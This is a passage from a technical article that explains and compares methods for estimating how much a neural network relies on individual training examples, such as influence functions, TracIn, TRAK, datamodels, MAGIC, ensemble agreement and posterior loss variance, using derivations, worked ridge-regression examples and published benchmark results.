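Nickl and colleagues extend the formula to neural networks. They treat common training algorithms as approximate forms of Bayesian updating, in which each example contributes a term to a distribution over the weights. To estimate the model without an example, they subtract that example's term, which in practice amounts to one training step on the example in the opposite direction. They call the general result the Memory-Perturbation Equation because the examples with the largest terms characterise the model's memory.

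With a normal distribution over the weights, the equation again gives error times variance. For a network with two classes, let $f_i$ be the output before the function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. Then

$$f_i(\theta^{\setminus i}) - f_i(\theta) \approx v_i e_i, \qquad \sigma(f_i(\theta^{\setminus i})) - \sigma(f_i(\theta)) \approx \sigma'(f_i)\, v_i e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is now the predicted probability minus the label, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$. The variance comes from the gradient of the output and the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. With more classes, Nickl and colleagues compute one value per class and add up their sizes.

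They tested the second formula by removing one example at a time and retraining the network. They did this for 1,000 random examples each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10, using small networks with between 62,000 and 895,000 weights. The estimates correlated well with the changes after retraining and ranked the examples in roughly the same order. Most examples had almost no effect when removed, and a small fraction accounted for most of the large changes. Some of the examples in that fraction looked mislabelled or ambiguous.

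The test probably makes the formula look more accurate than retraining from scratch would. Each retraining run started from the weights of the network that had trained on the removed example, with a starting learning rate ten or a hundred times lower than the original. Such fine-tuning can leave much of an example's influence in place, as with holdout retraining. The penalty on large weights should gradually reduce what the remaining examples don't support, but the network probably stays near the solution it started from, and the formula is based on the curvature at that solution.

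The test also computes the variance from an approximation to the curvature, so it doesn't show that disagreement among ten separately trained networks would work as well.

Memorised examples cause a further difficulty. Suppose that the network gives the odd Fashion-MNIST shirt a probability of 0.999 for its label, but would give it 0.12 if it had not been trained on that shirt. Removing the shirt would then lower the output before $\sigma$ by 8.9. Since the error is only 0.001, the first formula needs a variance of about 8,900 to predict this fall. Even with that variance, the second formula multiplies 8.9 by the slope at 0.999, which is about 0.001, and predicts that the probability will drop by 0.009 instead of 0.879. The predictions may still rank examples correctly, because 0.009 can be larger than the predictions for other examples, but the second formula greatly underestimates the effect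 of removing this one.

The networks in the test had training accuracies of 99.9% for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 95.0% for Fashion-MNIST, so many of the examples must have had small errors. Nickl and colleagues also predict the loss on test data by adding up the estimated loss on every training example after its own removal. The total matched the test loss almost perfectly as they varied the penalty on large weights. But the version that uses curvature in this way got worse when they let a network overfit Fashion-MNIST, and memorisation matters most when a network overfits.

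For whole classes in Fashion-MNIST, the estimates agree with the results of other methods. Nickl and colleagues estimated the effect of removing an entire class and found that shirts and pullovers were the most sensitive classes, and bags and trousers the least.

### The variance of the loss across posterior draws

Prediction variance ignores the label, so estimating the effect of removal also requires the error. Because the loss already includes the label, its spread across models can replace both quantities. For models drawn from a Bayesian posterior, an exact relation links this spread to the effect of removal.

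Give example $i$ a weight $w$, so that $w = 1$ means ordinary training and $w = 0$ means that the example is absent. If each loss $\ell_j$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label, and $p(\theta)$ is the prior, the posterior is

$$p_w(\theta) \propto p(\theta)\exp\Big(-w\,\ell_i(\theta) - \sum_{j\neq i}\ell_j(\theta)\Big).$$

Take any quantity $g(\theta)$ and ask how its posterior average $E_w[g]$ changes with $w$. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of $-\ell_i$, which contributes $-E_w[g\,\ell_i]$. Differentiating the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 contributes $+E_w[g]\,E_w[\ell_i]$. Together they give a covariance:

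$$\frac{d}{dw}E_w[g] = -\mathrm{Cov}_w(g, \ell_i).$$

Now let $g$ be the loss on example $i$ itself. The covariance becomes a variance, and adding up the changes as $w$ goes from 1 to 0 gives

$$E_0[\ell_i] - E_1[\ell_i] = \int_0^1 \mathrm{Var}_w(\ell_i)\,dw \;\approx\; \mathrm{Var}_1(\ell_i).$$

The left side is the removal effect, measured as the rise in expected loss on the example. It equals the variance of that loss, averaged over all values of the example's weight between 0 and 1. The approximation on the right uses only the variance at full weight, which can be estimated from models that all trained on the example. Since a variance is never negative, removing an example from the training data of an exact Bayesian model cannot lower the expected loss on that example.

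*Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2017) proves a general version of the covariance rule, under mild conditions that allow the derivative to move inside the average, and traces variants back to 1986. *Assessment of locally influential observations in Bayesian models* (Millar and Stewart, 2007) arrives at the variance of the loss by another route, showing that it determines how fast the KL divergence between the original and changed posteriors grows as an example's weight is slightly changed. *Local Influence on Posterior Distributions under Multiplicative Modes of Perturbation* (van der Linde, 2007) derives the same measure within a wider family of changes to the data model or the prior.

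The mean memorisation score equals the gap between training and test accuracy, and the mean variance similarly estimates how much higher a model's loss will be on new data than on training data. Plummer (2025), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, points out that the variances of all the training losses add up to the penalty in the Widely Applicable Information Criterion, which statisticians use to predict a model's loss on new data from its loss on training data.

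For linear regression with unit noise, Plummer's formula for the variance of the loss is $e_i^2 v_i + v_i^2/2$. The first term is large when the model gets the label wrong, and the second when few other examples constrain the prediction. In the ridge example, the first term makes up 98% of the total for the flipped label, and the second makes up 98% for the lone example.

| Example removed | Loss variance at full weight | Loss variance at zero weight | True rise in expected loss |
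|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member of the nine | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Member with the flipped label | 0.350 | 0.495 | 0.417 |
| Lone example | 0.421 | 60 | 5.04 |

The loss variance ranks all three examples correctly, and its estimates for the typical and flipped examples are within about 16% of the true values. Its estimate for the lone example is too small by a factor of 12. In the group of nine, the other eight members keep the prediction stable, so the variance hardly changes as the ninth's weight falls. Nothing else supports the prediction for the lone example, so the variance of its loss rises from 0.421 to 60 as its weight falls to zero.

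A weaker penalty makes this worse. With a penalty of 0.01, the true rise in expected loss is 50, while the variance at full weight is only 0.49. Plummer describes the same behaviour in terms of leverage, which measures how strongly an example's own label determines the model's prediction for it. As leverage approaches its maximum of 1, deletion-based measures grow without limit, but the variance at full weight does not. An isolated example that the model has memorised has leverage close to 1, so the estimate is least accurate for the examples that matter most here. It may still rank them near the top, but it understates the differences among them.

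The covariance rule also applies to a training example's influence on other predictions. If $g$ is the loss on a test example, the first-order effect of removing the training example is the covariance between its loss and the test loss across draws. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use this covariance to build an attribution method for large networks.

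### Where deep ensembles depart from the theory

A network that fits its training set almost perfectly has little error left, so its loss varies little. The ridge example can imitate this if each of its nine examples gets an extra feature that no other example has, standing in for the details that make each photograph unique. With a penalty of 0.1, the model can now fit the flipped label, and it predicts −0.85 for that example.

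Removing the flipped example changes its prediction by 1.73, compared with 0.11 for a typical member of the group when all the labels are correct. But the prediction variance is 0.918 for both, and the loss variances are nearly equal, at 0.443 and 0.422. The true rises in expected loss are 6.90 and 5.15, more than ten times the estimates.

The two remain distinguishable when the model fits less closely. With a penalty of 1, it predicts only −0.18 for the flipped example, and the loss variances are 0.514 and 0.153. This is another reason to include small or briefly trained networks in an ensemble.

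The Bayesian results also assume that the models are draws from a posterior, which networks trained with different seeds generally are not. In the ridge example, the penalised objective has only one minimum, so every seed leads to the same weights once training has converged. Models trained with different seeds would therefore agree perfectly on all ten examples, even though removing an example changes the prediction for it by between 0.001 and 0.909, depending on the example.

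*Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) notes that independently trained linear models can follow the posterior, but that standard neural networks do not. For linear models, this requires the random starting weights to affect the final ones, which a penalty with a single minimum prevents. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) attributes the networks' failure to the lack of random noise in ordinary training, which samplers that draw from the true posterior add to the weights at each step. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) explains that even an infinitely large ensemble would not reproduce the distribution around the posterior's peaks, because each member settles at a peak.

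Some researchers consider deep ensembles Bayesian. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that they can approximate an average over the posterior better than some explicitly Bayesian methods do, because they cover several separate regions of good solutions. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, prove that an ensemble can be an exact posterior average. In their proof, the prior is learned from the data and gives probability only to weights that fit the training set as well as possible.

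That result supports using ensembles as predictors, but it gives little support for using them to estimate the effect of removal. Under such a prior, every possible model fits the training data as well as any model can. If the best fit has nearly zero loss on each example, the variance of the loss is nearly zero too, and the identity implies that removing any example would have almost no effect. This is correct if the prior is fixed, because removing the odd shirt would leave a distribution over the same networks, all of which have memorised it. But real retraining would in effect change the prior as well, which the identity doesn't account for.

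Researchers have also designed ensembles that come closer to a true posterior. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) let the members interact during training and prove that the ensemble converges to a well-defined target. According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, such ensembles don't make better predictions than ordinary ones, but they could still be better at estimating removal effects.

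A deep network's many minima cause separate problems. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (2023), a statistical study of the same kind of sensitivity, assumes a regular model, whose posterior approaches a normal distribution as the amount of data grows, but a deep network's posterior has many peaks. Kreer and colleagues add that the curvature matrix of a deep network usually has no inverse, because the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss. The variance in the Memory-Perturbation Equation then depends on the penalty or another correction that makes the matrix invertible.

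Curvature at one minimum also can't predict what happens if retraining ends at a different one. An ensemble has an advantage here because its members reach different minima. But *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that an ensemble has only one point at each minimum, so it captures the differences between minima but misses the spread around them. When models trained from two seeds disagree about a picture, it may be because several solutions fit the data equally well, and the models might disagree just as much if the picture had never been in the training set.

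The variance decomposition for random subsets requires none of these assumptions. It holds for any training procedure, regardless of how many minima there are or how closely the models fit their data, because the out-models were actually trained without the example. In the ridge example with the extra features, training each model on a random 70% of the data would give the flipped example a between-group variance of about 0.6, compared with about 0.005 for a typical member of the group.

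## Influence functions and other attribution methods, judged against retraining

An influence function predicts the removal effect using a single trained model and no out-models. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s for small linear models, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into wide use in machine learning. Influence functions and their successors give more detail than ensemble agreement or holdout retraining, because they estimate how much each training example helped or harmed each prediction. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about how well these estimates match the results of retraining.

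### From one example's weight to a change in loss

The derivation starts by changing how much one training example counts. Add $\varepsilon$ times the loss of example $i$ to the total training loss:

$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \Big[ \sum_j L_j(\theta) + \varepsilon L_i(\theta) \Big].$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $\varepsilon = -1$ removes the example. Let $\theta$ be the trained network's weights, $g_i$ the gradient of $L_i$ at those weights, $H$ the curvature matrix (the Hessian) of the total loss, and $H_i$ the part of $H$ that comes from example $i$. The total loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and only $\varepsilon g_i$ remains. Moving the weights by $\Delta$ changes the gradient by about $(H + \varepsilon H_i)\Delta$. At the new minimum the two must cancel:

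$$\varepsilon g_i + (H + \varepsilon H_i)\Delta \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g_i.$$

The last expression drops $\varepsilon H_i$, which is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small. This is a Newton step, a jump to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. Setting $\varepsilon = -1$ and multiplying by $g_z$, the gradient of the loss on any chosen example $z$, gives the influence function:

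$$L_z(\theta^{\setminus i}) - L_z(\theta) \approx g_z^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

As before, a positive value means that the example helped. With $z = i$, the formula gives the self-influence, $g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i$.

The ridge regression data with nine identical examples and one lone example show the cost of dropping $H_i$.

| Example removed | Estimated rise in its own loss | True rise |
|---|---|---|
| Typical member of the nine | 0.000013 | 0.000016 |
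| Member with the flipped label | 0.344 | 0.410 |
| Lone example | 0.008 | 0.496 |

The estimate for the lone example is too small by a factor of 66, and the flipped label ranks first when the lone example should. Nearly all the curvature in the lone example's direction comes from that example, so $H_i$ is not negligible there. Keeping $H_i$ would make the predicted change in the weights exact for this model.

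For a network with $p$ weights, $H$ has $p^2$ entries, which is a trillion for a million weights. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out, because multiplying $H$ by a vector requires only a few gradient-like computations. They solve for $H^{-1}g_z$ by repeated multiplication, using either the whole training set or random samples from it. Each training example's influence on $z$ then takes only a dot product with $g_i$. Self-influence, however, requires a separate solution for every training example. Later methods such as EK-FAC instead fit a compact approximation to $H$ once, layer by layer, and reuse it.

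The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex. Deep networks generally violate these assumptions. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ to make it invertible.

Koh and Liang first tested logistic regression on MNIST, where influence-function predictions closely matched the results of retraining. They then tested a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.86. However, after removing each image, they continued training from the existing weights instead of retraining from scratch.

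### Adding up an example's effect during training

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which measures influence over the training run instead of at its end point. If each training step uses one example, the influence of a training example on $z$ is the total fall in the loss on $z$ over the steps that used that example. Summed over the training set, these influences equal the fall in the loss on $z$ from the start of training to the end.

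Measuring the loss on $z$ at every step would be slow, so TracIn approximates it. A step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_i$, which lowers the loss on $z$ by about $\eta\, g_z^\top g_i$. The practical version evaluates this product only at $k$ saved checkpoints (copies of the weights from during training):

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(i, z) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \eta_t\, g_z(\theta_t)^\top g_i(\theta_t).$$

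Self-influence is the sum of the squared gradient lengths, weighted by the learning rate, so computing it doesn't require curvature. On MNIST, the approximate change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

The earlier linear model with three weights shows how TracIn differs from an influence function. Example B has a feature of its own, and its prediction goes from 0 to 1 during training. Its final error is zero, so its gradient is zero and an influence function gives it a self-influence of zero. TracIn with small steps gives 0.5, which is the entire fall in B's loss and exactly how much removing B would raise it.

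TracIn is less accurate for common examples. If nine identical examples share a feature, TracIn assigns each a ninth of the fall in loss, about 0.056, although removing one would leave the trained prediction unchanged. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, because deleting one of several near-copies does not reveal their joint importance. TracIn therefore estimates an example's contribution to training, not the effect of removing it. The main evaluation of TracIn by Garima and colleagues used self-influence to look for mislabelled images and did not compare the scores with retraining.

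### The fragility results of 2020

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence functions on progressively larger networks. They began with a network small enough to compute the Hessian $H$ exactly, trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. The rank correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

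For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they selected the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test image, then retrained, leaving out one image at a time. The rank correlations below are for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network, with weight decay | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
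| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

With only 40 images, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation between about -0.31 and 0.31 in 95% of cases, so the lowest values can't be distinguished from zero. Weight decay also didn't always help. ResNet18 reached a correlation of 0.69 on CIFAR-10 without it.

On ImageNet, correlations between the influence estimates and the retraining results were below 0.15 for both test images. The researchers doubted the retraining results as much as the estimates. When they trained the original network for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million could hardly have had such a large effect, so the changes in loss they used as ground truth mostly reflected the extra training.

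### What influence functions estimate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch into five parts:

1. **Warm start:** an influence function describes a small move from the trained weights, but retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum.
2. **Proximity:** damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights.
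3. **Non-convergence:** if training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of further training on all the other examples.
4. **Linearisation:** the formula uses a straight-line approximation.
5. **Solver error:** in large networks, the computation of $H^{-1}g$ is itself approximate.

The first three dominated in every neural network they tested. Because these three come from the definition of the estimate and not from errors in computing it, Bae and colleagues defined a new target that includes them, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it for example $i$, start from the trained weights $\theta^s$ and minimise

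$$\frac1n\sum_j D_j(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac1n L_i(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2.$$

For an ordinary classifier, $D_j$ is the KL divergence from the original output on example $j$ to the new one. The objective raises the loss on example $i$ while penalising changes to the network's other predictions and to its weights.

They removed 20 random images from a tenth of MNIST, one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with each possible target. These are the rank correlations.

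| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates are clearly related to the PBRF but show no sign of predicting retraining from scratch. Basu and colleagues, however, had reported that their correlations changed little whether retraining started from scratch or from the trained weights. The choice of images may explain part of the disagreement. Basu and colleagues tested images with large estimated effects, while random images mostly have tiny effects that training noise can easily hide.

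Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), rather than the effect of retraining without an example, and remain useful for finding mislabelled examples. That is a reasonable defence of the technique, but it doesn't help someone who wants a memorisation score, because the PBRF penalises the large changes that would occur if a network had never trained on a memorised picture. Holdout retraining has the same problem because it also starts from the weights of a network already trained on the picture.

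Later replies questioned the tests themselves. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) first checked the method where its convexity assumption holds, then examined the metrics and procedures used to validate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF as its target and used a damped approximation to the curvature. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out tests are "not broken, just noisy", so a low correlation with one retrained model is weak evidence that an estimate of the average effect is wrong.

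Their own analysis also gives influence functions a firmer basis. Unrolled differentiation follows a small change in an example's importance through every training step to calculate its effect on the final weights. Under a decaying learning rate and several technical conditions, this effect converges to the influence function, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat. The result does not require a convex loss. In a regression task on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 0.9 late in training.

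Distributional attribution can measure how removing training examples changes a prediction's variance as well as its mean. It can also measure the Wasserstein distance between the distributions with and without those examples, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose training images whose removal should reduce the variance of a measurement without changing its mean much, and confirmed the choice by retraining. Ensemble agreement measures a related spread, but only for the full training set, so it doesn't show how the spread would change without a particular example.

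Careful leave-one-out tests are possible on a small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) describes one that used the language model GPT-2 small and 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each omitted one sequence, 2,550 runs in total. Models with the same seed shared their starting weights and batch order, so subtracting their results cancelled much of the noise.

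### Predicting the results of random subsets

Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect that is easier to measure. *Datamodels* (2022) uses this to fit attribution scores directly. It trains many networks on random subsets, as in the subset estimator, and then fits a linear regression for each prediction. The regression has one yes-or-no input per training example, indicating whether the subset contained that example, and the fitted coefficients are the influences. Without a penalty, each coefficient estimates roughly the same difference between in-models and out-models as the subset estimator. *Datamodels* adds a penalty that sets many small coefficients to zero.

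The fitted regressions made nearly perfect predictions for new CIFAR-10 subsets when the researchers averaged the outputs of 100 networks trained on each subset. But an accurate fit may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of networks, according to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023).

The same idea gives a test for any attribution method, which Park and colleagues call the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For a chosen example $z$:

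1. Draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, all the same size.
2. Train a network on each and record its output on $z$, $f_z(S_j)$.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores $\tau_i(z)$ of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between predictions and results.

$$\mathrm{LDS}(z) = \rho\Big( \big\{ f_z(S_j) \big\}_j,\; \big\{ \textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i(z) \big\}_j \Big).$$

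The final score is the average over many examples. Between 100 and 500 networks are usually enough, and the same networks can be used to evaluate every method.

Additive attribution scores cannot always rank training subsets correctly. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which a model succeeds only if it trains on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. Among subsets of two groups, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4} succeed, while {1, 2} and {3, 4} fail. Additive scores cannot rank all four successes above both failures, because ranking {1, 4} above {1, 2} requires group 4 to score higher than group 2, while ranking {2, 3} above {3, 4} requires the opposite.

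The LDS tests how well a method predicts the combined effect of many training examples on a model's prediction, usually for a test image. A method could do this well and still misjudge memorisation, such as how much a network relies on one unusual training image to classify that same image.

### TRAK and averaging over models

TRAK aims to approach the accuracy of datamodels with only a few trained networks. For each network, it computes the gradient of the output for every example and multiplies it by a random matrix, which compresses millions of numbers into a much shorter list. It then uses these lists as the features of a logistic regression, for which statisticians have a good formula for the effect of removing an example. The formula resembles the product of error and variance in linear regression and can include a correction for leverage. TRAK then averages the estimates over the networks.

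Park and colleagues report that TRAK matched datamodels on CIFAR-10 and a language task while using 100 to 1,000 times less computation. It also had a much higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than TracIn and the influence functions they tested.

Averaging helps because each network's gradients reflect its own random seed as well as the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the same reason. Suppose that each network's predictions consist of a part common to all seeds and independent noise, with $c$ times the variance of the common part. If an unlimited number of networks would give a correlation of $\rho_\infty$ with the retraining results, then $E$ networks give about

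$$\rho_E = \frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1 + c/E}}.$$

With $\rho_\infty = 0.6$ and $c = 8$, one network gives 0.20, ten give 0.45 and fifty give 0.56. Attribution therefore averages away the differences between seeds that ensemble agreement uses as its score.

Noise in the retrained networks also lowers the LDS. If seeds cause as much variation in the retrained outputs as the choice of subset does, and only one network is trained per subset, even perfect attribution scores can reach a correlation of only about 0.71. Averaging five networks per subset raises the limit to 0.91, so uncorrected LDS values from experiments with different numbers of seeds are not directly comparable. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* proposes a correction for this noise. It also estimates the noise in the attribution scores from differences between ensemble members, and uses the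 estimate to forecast the LDS of a larger ensemble.

### MAGIC and a fixed random seed

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) remove seed noise by fixing the starting weights and batch order. They then ask how that training run would have turned out with different data. The result depends only on the data, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

MAGIC replaces the approximate influence function with an exact derivative. It works backwards from the final loss through every training step to calculate how a small change in each example's weight in the training loss would have affected that final loss. To save memory, it stores only some intermediate states and recomputes the others when needed.

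Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 by removing random sets of 1% of the images and retraining. MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. It reached 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. Its predictions were also close to the retraining results in absolute size, whereas those from TRAK and EK-FAC needed rescaling. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the removed share rose towards 20%, because a derivative describes only small changes.

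These results are a major advance, although the comparison partly reflects the choice of target. TRAK estimates the average effect over seeds, but this test measures its accuracy on individual seeds. MAGIC can also estimate the average, but only by repeating the calculation for several seeds.

Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and adapting them can take work. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then omit the effect of the data used in those steps. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise finds that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe. Its retraining checks restart from a saved state with the same batch order, and each score applies only to a specified stretch of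 training.

Even an exact derivative can poorly predict the effect of removing a memorised example. Suppose example B has weight $w$ during training. When the steps are small, its final loss is $\tfrac12 e^{-2wT}$, where $T$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. With $T = 5$, the derivative at full weight predicts that removal will raise the loss by 0.0002, but the true rise is 0.5. Halving the weight raises the loss to only 0.003, so almost all of the increase occurs as the weight approaches zero. The published tests don't cover this case, because they measure the effect of random removals on test images.

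The amount of computation is another obstacle to using MAGIC for self-influence. MAGIC calculates the influence of every training example on one prediction with 3 to 5 times the computation of training, which took 15 minutes on one processor for CIFAR-10. Self-influence requires a separate calculation for each of the 50,000 training images, which is equivalent to at least 150,000 training runs. Removing each image in turn and retraining with the same seed would take only 50,000 runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses how to estimate influences on many predictions with limited computation.

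### Influence from loss covariances

Kreer and colleagues estimate influence without using the inverse of $H$ or differentiating through training. Their Bayesian influence function applies the covariance rule behind the posterior-variance identity, which requires samples from a posterior.

One attribution method samples networks near a trained one, because sampling from a posterior over all possible networks is impossible in practice. Each sampling step moves the weights down the loss gradient for a small batch, pulls them back towards the trained network, and adds random noise. At each recorded step, the method computes the losses on all the training examples and on chosen predictions. The influence of an example on a prediction is the covariance of their losses across the recorded steps, and an example's self-influence is the variance of its own loss.

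In tests with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, repeated with five seeds, this Bayesian method matched the LDS of EK-FAC within the margin of error, doing slightly better with small datasets and slightly worse with large ones. Both methods beat TRAK. Sampling took about five times as long as EK-FAC for these small networks, but was about 100 times faster for the largest language models tested, with only 18 queries. That speed comparison did not include retraining. In a separate retraining test on a 14-million-weight language model, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

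A researcher with an ordinary ensemble could compute the same covariances from its members' losses. With only ten models, however, the estimates would be very noisy, because a correlation estimated from ten independent draws has a standard error of about 0.33 when the true value is zero. The covariance rule also does not strictly apply to networks that differ only in seed.

The best approximate method varies by benchmark. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, beats gradient-based attribution on some language-model benchmarks and loses to it on others.

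### What each method gives and needs

| Method | Result | Access needed | Main computation | Effect of the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble agreement | One unsigned number per example | Outputs of several models | About ten training runs, or none if the models exist | Contributes to the score |
| Holdout retraining | One unsigned number per example | Outputs, and the ability to continue training | One short training phase | Noise from one starting model and one second phase |
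| Influence function | Signed score for each pair | Gradients and curvature | One solution per prediction, or one reusable curvature fit | Noise from one model |
| TracIn | Signed score for each pair | Gradients at saved checkpoints | One gradient per example per checkpoint | Noise from one training run |
| TRAK | Signed score for each pair | Gradients from several models | A few training runs and one gradient per example per model | Reduced by averaging |
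| Datamodels | Signed score for each pair | Outputs, and a record of each subset | Up to hundreds of thousands of training runs | Reduced by averaging |
| Bayesian influence function | Signed score for each pair | Gradients for sampling, losses for scoring | Losses on all examples at every draw | Noise from one model and the sampler |
| MAGIC | Signed score for each pair | The full training procedure | 3 to 5 training runs per prediction | Fixed |

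Koh and Liang show how signed influence scores can help explain a model's error. They trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital, after altering the data so that three of the four children in the training set had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such child, the influence function ranked the four training children highest, each with 30 to 40 times the influence of the next patient. The three readmitted children had pushed the prediction towards the error and the fourth away from it. Ensemble agreement might have shown that the models disagreed about this child, but it could not have linked the error to those four patients.

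The sign matters much less for memorisation. Self-influence is never negative in TracIn, where it is a sum of squares, or in the Bayesian method, where it is a variance. The same is true of influence functions when the curvature matrix is positive definite, as damping is meant to ensure. These methods therefore also give one unsigned number for how much a network relies on an example to predict that same example. Their main advantage over the two low-compute scores is that they use the recorded label. The gradient for a picture labelled "shirt" is large if the network predicts "dress", even when every network in an ensemble confidently makes the same mistake.

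## How closely the scores agree when measured side by side

Carlini and colleagues compared ensemble agreement and holdout retraining with three other scores on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The first, mean confidence, comes from the same ensemble as the agreement score. The second, adversarial distance, is the size of the smallest change to an image's pixels that changes the model's classification. The third, a privacy-based score, uses models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect a model. It ranks each example by the strongest privacy setting at which models still reliably classify it correctly.

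### The 2019 comparison

The five scores correlate strongly overall. Ensemble agreement and mean confidence are the closest pair, as expected, since both summarise the same outputs. More surprisingly, holdout retraining correlates very strongly with adversarial distance on the three smaller datasets. Carlini and colleagues suggest that both measure how close an example lies to the decision boundary, where the model's predicted class changes. An adversarial change moves the example across this boundary, while fine-tuning moves the boundary itself.

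On ImageNet, adversarial distance correlates most with ensemble agreement and mean confidence instead. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task. On ImageNet, a model's confidence may indicate how near an image is to the decision boundary, while on MNIST the models are almost certain about nearly every image. But the ImageNet ensemble mixed architectures, while the others varied only the seed, and that difference could also explain the change.

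An example can lie close to the decision boundary even if its classification doesn't depend on its being in the training set. Models classify the handwritten ones in MNIST with very high average confidence, yet a small change can turn a one into another digit. Since the training set contains thousands of ones, removing a typical one should have almost no effect. A score that closely follows adversarial distance may therefore rank such digits as less well represented than they are.

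### What people chose as the worst image

Carlini and colleagues also checked the scores against human judgement. They had 400 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk assess over 100,000 images from the three smaller datasets. Each screen showed nine random images from one class, and each person picked either the best or the worst. By all five scores, people mostly chose poorly represented images as the worst and better represented ones as the best.

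The agreement was far from complete. On MNIST, 25% of the images that people chose as the worst were in the bottom tenth by adversarial distance, compared with the 10% expected from random choices. Always picking the lowest-ranked image in each grid of nine would give only 61%, because 39% of random grids contain no image from the bottom tenth.

Disagreement between people probably doesn't explain most of that gap. In a side study, 50 people saw identical grids and agreed 80% of the time on the worst image. They agreed only 27% of the time on the best image, compared with 11% by chance.

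The instructions told people to pick any image that did not belong to the named class or, if they all belonged, the one that was hardest to recognise. The study therefore tested whether the scores identify mislabelled or unclear images. A clear photograph of an oddly shaped bag could have a high memorisation score even if nobody picked it.

### A common factor on CIFAR-10

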